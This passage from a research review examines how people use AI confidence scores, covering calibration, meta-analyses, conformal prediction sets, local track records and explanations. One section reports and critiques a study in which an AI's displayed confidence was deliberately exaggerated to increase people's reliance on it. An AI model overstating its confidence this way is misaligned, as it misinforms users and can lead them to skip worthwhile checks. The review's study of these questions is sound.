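Participants came surprisingly close to the ideal. In two rows they slightly exceeded it, which is possible because the calculation ignores that people find some cases easier than others. The inversion also occurred, as people did significantly better with the AI that was right 55% of the time than with any of the more accurate AIs whose AUC was 0.89 or lower.

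This is good evidence that lay people can use scores that discriminate well, but the strongest results depend on an AUC of 0.99, far above the usual range for language models on factual questions. In the dot experiment, raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.76, a more typical value, increased final accuracy by only two points. Every participant saw a confidence score, so the experiment compares better scores with worse ones but can't show the effect of having a score at all.

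The formula also assumes that people are as accurate when the AI is wrong as when it is right. That was probably close to true for the dots task, because every animation contained the same mix of colours. It was not true for the income predictions, where the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. An AI with excellent discrimination would help less on such a task.

### Evidence from experts

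Some of the earliest good results came from pilots. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle in-flight icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All of them knew how reliable the system was overall, and half also received continually updated information about its confidence.

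The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. Because the other pilots already knew the system's overall reliability, the benefit probably came from knowing when to doubt it. Unlike many chatbot users, the pilots had the training to judge whether their response was working and could see the result soon enough to try something else.

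However, experts don't always pay attention to confidence. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced trivia players competing in teams. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. The AIs' confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched answers. An experienced trivia player also coded the reasons teams gave in recordings of their discussions. Only 2.2% of decisions were based on confidence scores, compared with 54.8% on agreement between the AIs and 35.0% on the players' own knowledge.

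The teams were probably wise to ignore the scores. When they followed the scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they followed their own knowledge. Different developers had built the AIs, so the same percentage could mean different things. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while another correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%.

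Teams' final answers were still right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI. They also became better over time at choosing between AIs that disagreed. But an AI that agreed with them could mislead them. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The study is observational, and the 2.2% could be too low because players may not have mentioned everything that influenced them.

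Seeing how often an AI is right may also influence lay users more than its confidence scores do. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which stated confidence affected whether people believed an AI was correct, but the AI's observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice.

### Comparing the AI's confidence with one's own

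In most of these experiments, people choose between two uncertain answers. Suppose the buyer is 60% sure that the DP-710 is the right part, while the chatbot gives the DP-740 a score of 85%. If there is no time to check, the buyer should follow the chatbot. If the chatbot's score were 50%, the buyer should choose the DP-710. This works only if both numbers are roughly right, so even a perfectly calibrated display can lead to bad decisions if users misjudge how likely they are to be right.

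People seem to consider their own confidence when deciding whether to follow the AI. In one of the visual-puzzle experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. Each additional point was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer when it conflicted with their own. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also found that people changed their answers less often when they had been confident in them.

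But an AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, recruited 270 adults in the United States for an income-prediction task like the one Zhang and colleagues used. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each of their own predictions. In the middle stage, they rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer and confidence score for that case. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to perfectly calibrated overall.

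While participants worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's average confidence. The gap shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations, and much of the change remained when they worked alone again. Some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, so working with it didn't simply raise everyone's confidence. Participants' accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout.

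The AI's role made no significant difference, whether it advised people, had an equal say or made the final decision. But when participants learned after each case whether they had been right, their confidence moved less, and by the last stage it was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

For most participants, moving closer to the AI's confidence worsened their calibration. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving toward its 80% confidence took them further from their actual accuracy. At the start, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate, but this weak correlation (0.17) had almost disappeared by the later stages.

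This could hurt the dishwasher buyer. A buyer who guesses the right part 60% of the time, and knows it, should accept a chatbot's answer marked 70% confident. After seeing many answers marked 85%, the same buyer might feel 75% sure of their own next guess and reject the chatbot's 70% answer. Their chance of getting the right part would fall from 70% to 60%, even though the chatbot's score was accurate.

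Li and colleagues found some evidence of this problem among the 90 people who received AI advice. Those with worse calibration rejected more correct advice and had lower final accuracy, though they also accepted less incorrect advice. These correlations are modest and don't prove that the change in confidence caused the worse decisions. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answers without its scores, so it's hard to know how much of the change was due to the display.

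The AI's confidence may also affect how confident people are in their final decisions. When the AI advised them, participants' average confidence went from 8 points away from the AI's average for their first answers to 3 points away for their final answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were also more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. This is reasonable if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but otherwise a display could make people surer of decisions that are no better.

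### Results across many experiments

The main synthesis of this research, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found no general benefit from showing confidence. It analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. Whether an experiment displayed the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either comparison.

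The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it.

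The analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that adding a percentage will improve decisions, but their suggestion that researchers may want to pay less attention to confidence displays goes somewhat too far. The analysis compares experiments that showed confidence with others that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AIs. If some displays worked like display A and others like display B, the average effect could be close to zero even though some of them helped. The analysis also doesn't account for how well the scores separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which mattered so much in the dot experiment.

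*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of 28 studies, looked at trust rather than decisions. It found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, with null results in 23 of the studies. This should reassure designers who fear that admitting doubt will drive users away, although the review covers uncertain evidence in general rather than AI confidence scores.

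In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Compared with whichever of the two did better alone, people working with an AI performed better with feedback than without it, by about a third of a standard deviation. The evidence for this was tentative, but it was stronger for experiments in which the AI also explained its answers.

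People may need feedback to learn how far to trust a confidence score, so experiments without it could underestimate how much confidence displays help. But Berger and colleagues give no separate result for confidence, and none of the papers had randomly varied whether people received feedback. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the scores didn't make participants significantly more accurate, even though they learned the right answer after every case.

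## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong?

Many of the experiments described so far gave people scores that were at least roughly accurate. Real scores are often too high and sometimes too low, so a user who acts on them may check too little or too much. Some scores also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to correct.

### Which errors can users correct?

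Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about dishwasher parts. It gets 90% of the 50 easy questions right and 60% of the 50 hard ones. A check costs 10 and a mistake costs 50, so an answer is worth checking when it has less than an 80% chance of being right. The table shows a user's costs under four invented sets of confidence scores, first if the user takes the scores at face value and then if the user has learned from experience how often answers with each score are right.

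| Scores | Easy questions | Hard questions | Cost at face value | Cost after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 60% | 750 | 750 |
| Too high | 98% | 85% | 1,250 | 750 |
| Too low | 70% | 40% | 1,000 | 750 |
| No separation | 75% | 75% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the scores are too high, the user never checks and accepts all 25 mistakes. When they are too low, the user checks everything, including easy answers that were safe to accept. Experience can correct both errors. Once the user knows that 85% from this chatbot means 60%, they check the hard answers. But experience can't help with the last set, because easy and hard questions have the same score.

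Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people learn to reinterpret confidence scores. They showed 200 adults short animations of coloured dots, each followed by an AI's judgement of which colour was most common and its confidence score. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right, then immediately found out whether it was. The colours were equally common, so participants could only go by the score. The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four kinds of score.

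| Scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end, when they were accepting 92% of its right ones. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple formula. If $c$ is the displayed score and $v$ is the chance of being right that a person reads into it, then

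$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is their sensitivity to its scores. Both change after each result. By this formula, people in the overconfident group initially took a score of 60% to mean about 70%. By the last trial they took it to mean about 32%, which was still too generous but much closer to the truth.

The reversed scores were harder to learn. Among people who saw them, 44% were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most people start out believing that higher confidence means higher accuracy, and those who failed to reverse that belief mostly ended up ignoring the scores.

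These were good conditions for learning, because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99) and participants found out every time whether the answer was right. Chatbot users often don't find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was either always right or always wrong until the final question. With feedback after each conversation, participants trusted the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time. The assistants showed no confidence scores, but someone who can't tell that an assistant is always wrong is unlikely to notice that answers shown with 85% confidence are right only 70% of the time.

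### Confident when wrong, hesitant when right

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested a more extreme failure. Their 184 participants each worked through 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers, following these steps:

1. They chose an answer and rated their confidence in it.
2. They saw the AI's answer, with a phrase stating that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.
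3. They kept or changed their answer, rated their confidence again and rated how useful the advice was.

The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the 20 puzzles. People in an earlier pilot got only about 26% right on their own, so the advice was worth having. On eight puzzles, the AI showed high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. On seven, this was reversed, and on the remaining five, it showed medium confidence.

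| | Confidence matched correctness | Confidence was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, relative to staying right | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Rejecting the AI's right answer after a wrong first answer, relative to accepting it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The last two rows are ratios of odds, and a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the better choice. Confident errors led more people to abandon a right answer, though most still kept it. Low confidence in correct answers had a larger effect. When the AI was right but only slightly confident, most people who started with a wrong answer stuck with it.

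Fregosi and colleagues call the matched scores "calibrated", but they use the word much more strictly than usual. Calibrated scores normally include some confident errors, but here every confident error counted as miscalibrated. The matched scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones in every case, which no real chatbot's scores do, so the study compared an ideal signal with a reversed one.

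Participants also could have produced these results without noticing which labels were misleading. They tended to follow confident advice and resist hesitant advice, which helped on some puzzles and hurt on others. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have detected the mismatches, because they rated the matched advice slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But people rated highly confident advice much more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87), so the gap could also arise if slightly more of the matched advice was highly confident.

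No one saw the AI's answers without a confidence label, so the 20 points don't measure the benefit of displaying confidence. The medium labels are a rough substitute for having no label. By the researchers' measure, people relied on the AI appropriately in 47% of matched cases, 43% of medium ones and 25% of reversed ones. Misleading labels may have hurt more than accurate ones helped, although each kind of label came with different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard.

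### Do users notice, and does a warning help?

Two other experiments used smaller, more realistic errors in the displayed confidence. Researchers asked 252 adults to identify photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco with help from an AI. People were right 65% of the time on their own. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photographs, participants judged 30 more without finding out which answers were right.

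In one experiment, 126 people were told nothing about the quality of the AI's confidence scores and had difficulty noticing when the scores were too high or too low. They followed more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more right advice when it was underconfident. Both errors reduced the benefit of the AI's help.

In the other experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants before the practice round whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each practice answer and on the AI's overall accuracy. Most people now recognized the problem, and those with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice than before. But they also failed to switch to right advice 80% of the time, up from 73%, and their final accuracy was no better. Advice from the overconfident AI raised accuracy by 8.0 points and advice from the underconfident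 one by 7.0, compared with 12.5 for the well-calibrated one.

The warning made people distrust the AI's answers as well as its scores, even though the answers were equally accurate in every group. A better response to an AI that overstates its confidence by ten points would be to subtract ten from each score and keep using it. The warning may have made that harder because its example was an AI that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A more useful warning might be "answers marked 85% are right about 75% of the time", although a developer who knew that could display 75% instead.

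### How a few confident errors damage trust

Users who do get feedback may overreact to it. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw an AI's answers to 60 invented questions, such as which painting turned up in a hidden vault in 2020, along with its confidence in each answer. For each answer, they decided whether it was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision and then learned the result.

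Normally the AI was right about 70% of the time, with confidence scores of 45–85% on right answers and 20–55% on wrong ones. The researchers call these answers calibrated, but the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than most real scores do, because every answer scored above 55% was right. One group saw only these normal answers. After ten of them, a second group saw five wrong answers with scores of 70–100%, and a third saw five right answers with scores of 10–40%. Both of these groups then saw normal answers for the last 45 questions.

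People who saw only normal answers bet seven cents on average, while those who saw confident errors bet five. After the five unusual answers, people who had seen confident errors earned 4.0 cents per question and those who had seen hesitant right answers earned 4.2, compared with 5.2 for the group that saw only normal answers. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* notes that people also penalize human advisers for being confident and wrong when they can see how accurate the advisers are. The chatbot users in Warren and colleagues' experiment also lost more trust after seeing high confidence.

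The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct decisions, up to question 40 | Correct decisions, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

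A single error had no clear effect on bets. After five or nine errors, people's judgement of the AI recovered noticeably, but their bets hardly did. A winning bet gained as much as a losing bet lost, so anyone more likely to be right than wrong should have bet the full ten cents every time. Much of the lasting damage was therefore that people bet too cautiously even though they could again tell right answers from wrong ones.

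Distrust also spread to other subjects. When Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put confident errors in only one of them, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. Someone who buys the wrong pump on a chatbot's confident advice might then doubt its good advice about taxes.

The average session lasted under seven minutes, so "slow recovery" here means that recovery took dozens of questions rather than weeks. The errors also came in a row, which gave participants good reason to suspect that something had broken. Dhuliawala and colleagues think longer gaps between uses might soften the reaction.

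### Adjusting scores for how people weigh probabilities

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibrating predictions made no clear difference to people's trust or to how closely their actions followed the numbers. A change in behavior would be expected if wrong scores do harm. In the study, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 played loan officers and saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned each outcome.

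However, the original scores weren't far wrong. Their ECE was 0.09 for rain and 0.06 for loans, and calibration reduced both to below 0.01. People who treat a percentage as a rough signal may not respond to a change of six to nine points.

Nizri and colleagues also tried a further correction. According to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, a model of how people make risky choices, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A probability $p$ feels like

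$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The researchers used $\gamma=0.71$, an estimate for Americans. With that value, 5% feels like 11%, and 85% feels like 73%. A designer who wants people to treat an answer as 85% likely would have to display about 94%. The approximate formula that Nizri and colleagues used gives about 98% instead.

In both tasks, people's actions followed the calibrated predictions more closely with this correction, while their stated trust stayed about the same. The researchers didn't measure whether people made better decisions, and a closer match doesn't mean they did. The correction could also harm someone who uses the number in a calculation. If the display shows 98% for an answer that is 85% likely to be right, the score passes the 95% limit for the expensive part, and the buyer orders it without phoning.

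### The case for exaggerating confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve people's decisions even when the original scores are well calibrated. They recorded how 246 people used advice on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, spotting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The advice was presented as an AI's but came from averaging earlier participants' answers, and its confidence scores were roughly calibrated. People changed their responses about half the time after seeing the advice. Their final answers were 74–77% accurate, although the advice was 78–90% accurate and the researchers had told them it was right about 80% of the time.

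The researchers then built a model of this behaviour and used it to find the exaggeration that should make people most accurate. For an answer with a true confidence of $c$, the displayed score $d$ is given by

$$\ln\frac{d}{1-d}=\alpha\ln\frac{c}{1-c}+\beta$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 1, for example, a confidence score of 50% would become 73%, 70% would become 86% and 85% would become 94%. New participants saw either the original or the exaggerated scores, and the exaggerated scores raised final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, those who saw exaggerated scores did better by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities.

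The gain depends on the AI being better than its users. On a question with two options, if a person and an AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the person is right with probability $a$, the AI with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is the one who is right is

$$\frac{q(1-a)}{q(1-a)+a(1-q)}$$

which is above one half only when $q>a$. Applied to the four tasks, the formula gives these results.

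| Task | People alone | AI | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 84% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 57% |

If users switched to the AI's answer ten more times, they would gain about seven correct answers on paintings but only one or two on sarcasm. This fits the experiment, where exaggerating the AI's confidence helped most with paintings and cities. If the AI were less accurate than its users, the same extra reliance would lower their accuracy.

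The exaggerated scores also seem to have worked by making people rely on the AI more in general, not by helping them choose when to rely on it. In another test, on paintings, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed one group the same high confidence for every answer. After adjustment for people's first answers, accuracy rose by 29.1 points in that group, 28.5 in the group shown exaggerated scores and 19.0 in the group shown the original scores. The constant score did as well as the exaggerated ones even though it gave no information about individual answers, but each group had only about 25 people.

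The case for exaggerating confidence also depends on people underusing advice, which they did in these tasks but may not do with chatbots. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on AI assistants tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In one of their experiments, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Exaggerated scores would make such users more likely to overrely on AI.

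Another objection is that exaggeration misinforms people. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI could mislead users, and they don't recommend the method for practical use. Their participants could only accept the advice or keep their own answer, but a dishwasher buyer can also phone the manufacturer. If an answer that is 70% likely to be right appears as 86%, the buyer of the cheaper part will skip a call that was worth making. Li and colleagues also found that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the AI's, so exaggerated scores might help people who underrate themselves but make others overconfident.

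Finally, the benefit may not last. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and didn't study how people adapt over time. Their exaggeration formula has the same form as the one Li and Steyvers use to describe how people reinterpret scores, so users who regularly find out the right answers could learn to correct for the exaggeration. If the AI made several confident errors in a row early on, they might instead become as wary as the people in the betting game.

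## Which aids and which user differences change how well a display works?

Even an accurate 85% confidence score leaves out information the dishwasher buyer could use, such as which other parts might fit, why the chatbot is unsure, and how often it has been right about similar machines. Designers have tried adding each of these to the score. Some have also had people give their own answer before they see the AI's.

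### A picture of the whole range of predictions

A distribution display shows how likely each possible value is, usually as a curve. It suits questions with a numerical answer. Suppose the buyer asks what the repair will cost, and a replacement dishwasher costs 160. The chatbot's best estimate is 140, so repairing looks cheaper. The curve behind that estimate might have one narrow peak around 140. Or it might have two equal peaks, at 60 if only the pump has failed and at 220 if the control board has failed too. The average is 140 either way, but with two peaks it is worth paying 10 for a diagnosis first. Repairing straight away would cost 140 on average. Diagnosing the fault, and replacing the machine if the board has failed, would cost

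$$10+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 60+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 160=120$$

To see this, the buyer has to read the scale, notice the second peak and compare it with the price of a new machine. That takes longer than reading "140". The delay could help if it makes people think before accepting an estimate, but someone in a hurry might just look for the middle of the curve. In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied how lay decision-makers perceive and interpret uncertainty when working with an AI.

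In an experiment on apartment rents, McGrath and colleagues (2023, *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*) found that people's estimates were closer to the model's when they saw its distribution, regardless of the distribution's shape or width. A wide distribution means the model is unsure, so people should have given its estimate less weight. Seeing the distribution seems to have made people agree with the model more without helping them decide when to agree.

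### Sets of possible answers

For questions with a fixed list of answers, a designer can show every answer that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a way to build such sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. With 99 past questions, it works like this:

1. Engineers collect the questions and their correct answers, leaving out any that they used to train the model.
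2. For each question, they subtract the probability the model gave to the correct answer from 1. A high result means that the model considered the correct answer unlikely.
3. They sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off, $\hat q$.
4. For a new question $x$, they show every answer $y$ that meets the cut-off:

$$C(x)=\{\,y : 1-p(y\mid x)\le \hat q\,\}$$

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every part with a probability of at least 15%. If we take the shares from the ten repeated replies as probabilities, the buyer would see the DP-740 (70%) and the DP-710 (20%), but not the DP-470 (10%). For a more familiar machine, the set might contain a single part, so the size of the set shows how uncertain the model is.

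The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the old ones, and it is only an average. If the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time for the 80% of questions that are easy, and 70% of the time for the other 20%, the overall rate is still 90%. A buyer with an unusual dishwasher could easily assume the 90% applies to that machine.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested conformal prediction sets on three tasks that need no special knowledge: naming an object from a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, one group of 50 people had no help, another saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer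 about equally often. Participants learned the right answer after every question.

People shown conformal sets were significantly more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people who always saw three answers. In a follow-up where the sets averaged 2.77 answers instead of 2.49, accuracy was 56.9%. People did best when the set contained only one answer, which happened less often in the follow-up.

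A set with one answer is a single recommendation that the model is fairly sure of, so part of the benefit may come from knowing when to accept the model's first choice. A good confidence score could also show this. Cresswell and colleagues had no group that saw one answer with a percentage, so they couldn't compare the two displays. On the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it than they did with any of the lists. The sets also lowered people's accuracy on some objects that the model recognized poorly, such as batteries and bandages.

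*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compares prediction sets to percentages. Its 600 American participants chose labels for photographs from a list of 1,000. Some had no help from an AI, while others saw the AI's top answer with a percentage, its top ten answers with percentages, or a conformal prediction set without percentages. The researchers had distorted some of the photographs, with blur or frost, for example, so that they no longer resembled the ones used to build the sets. The table shows how often people chose the right label.

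| Photographs | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, easy for the model | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, hard, sets of about 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, sets of about 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets of labels helped people most when the model's first choice was often wrong, and hindered them when it was right. On hard ordinary photographs, accuracy was 74.2% with sets averaging about 8 labels and 52.8% with sets averaging about 51. In the last row, people with no AI got 52.2% right, so a list of 91 labels did not help. Nine out of ten sets for hard distorted photographs contained the right label, but people found it only about half the time.

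Designers also have to decide whether people may choose an answer outside the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) tested both rules and found that people were more likely to succeed with smaller sets. Restricting the choice stops people from picking answers the model rates as unlikely, but it guarantees a mistake whenever the right answer is missing from the set. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites work that formalizes this concern, and other work in which people were more accurate with specially built sets than with standard conformal ones.

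A set also doesn't give the buyer the number needed to apply the checking rule. "DP-740 or DP-710" looks the same whether the first part has a 70% or a 50% chance of being right. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the similar point that the best way to use a set is underdefined. For short sets, listing each part with its probability would supply the missing number and also show the buyer which two part numbers to ask the manufacturer about.

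### The AI's record on similar cases

A local track record shows how often the AI was right on past cases that resemble the current one. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared such a record with a confidence score in an experiment with 272 American adults, who judged whether various Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers built the track record in four steps:

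1. They trained a model to predict income from facts such as age, education and hours worked.
2. For each person in the training data, they noted whether the model's prediction was right.
3. They trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those facts, to predict where the model went wrong. The tree sorted people into groups.
4. For each group, they calculated how often the model had been right and displayed it as the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals", such as 82.5%.

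Participants did ten practice cases and then 40 that earned a bonus, and learned after each case whether they had been right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40. The researchers chose its eight errors so that four had misleadingly high confidence scores and four had suitably low ones. The last three columns of the table compare participants' odds of following the AI with the odds for people who saw only its predictions, so a value of 2 means twice the odds.

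| Shown with the prediction | Final accuracy | AI right | AI wrong, high score | AI wrong, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "80% accurate" overall | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Confidence score | 82.5% | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Local track record | 81.5% | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

People without an AI averaged 78.0% accuracy. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy made them somewhat more willing to follow it whether it was right or wrong, although the increases for wrong advice could be due to chance. It did not significantly improve their decisions. The confidence score and the local record both made people more selective about when to follow the AI. Both groups did significantly better than people without an AI and slightly better than the AI itself, which was right 80% of the time. The researchers recruited the group without an AI separately, so the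 comparison with that group is weaker than a fully randomized one.

Low numbers helped people reject the AI's errors, but high numbers made them more likely to accept errors. The local record seems to have misled people a little less than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also couldn't show whether a local record helps people notice when a score is overconfident, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases where the record and the score were either both above 80% or both below it.

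The researchers later applied these results to medicine in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), an article about doctors. The article presents the local record as the aid that helped, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support that emphasis. The ordinary confidence score did at least as well overall, and people with the local record followed confident errors more often than people who saw no score. The participants were also members of the public, not doctors.

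Another experiment suggests that a record can sometimes get people to use a score they would otherwise ignore. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin marks were cancerous, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 12. Different groups saw no confidence score, the model's original percentage, a better calibrated percentage, or a frequency. The frequency described what would happen in 100 similar cases, such as how many the AI would call benign and how many of those would really be benign.

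People who saw the AI's confidence as a frequency switched to its answer more often when its confidence was higher, but confidence had no detectable effect on switching among people who saw either percentage. Zukerman and Maruf, however, found almost no difference between formats, and Cao and colleagues had only about a dozen people in each group.

None of the displays reduced overreliance. When the AI contradicted a participant's correct answer, participants switched to its answer 44% of the time with no score and 57% with the frequency, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the AI's three errors had original confidence scores of 82% and 94%, so paying attention to confidence would not have helped people avoid them. Before seeing the AI's answer, 86% of participants had been right on the question where its score was 94%.

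### Explanations and statements of what the AI does well

A chatbot may be unsure because it has seen little information about the buyer's dishwasher, or because the manufacturer fitted two different pumps to the same model. A call to the manufacturer should settle the first case, but in the second the buyer may have to open the machine to find out. A buyer who sees only "85%" can't tell which case applies. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues study how people rely on AI advice under these two kinds of uncertainty, called epistemic and aleatoric. Asrzad and colleagues found that people respond more strongly to randomness in the data, which suggests that the reason for uncertainty can matter as well as the amount.

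However, the stated reason has to be the real one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes work on explaining uncertainty in fact-checking, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. If a chatbot gives a poor catalogue as the reason when it really confused two model numbers, the buyer will check the wrong thing.

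The effects of explaining an answer have varied widely by task. In the law-school logic test in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the probabilities didn't help, but ChatGPT-5's written explanations did. People who saw these explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the answers. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5%. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, above the AI's 60%. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy to only 55.5%.

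Explanations helped much less with the visual puzzles. People who read explanations agreed with 84.2% of the right answers but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, though the differences between displays were not significant. Explanations probably helped less here because readers can test a verbal argument one step at a time, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit in the logic test is uncertain.

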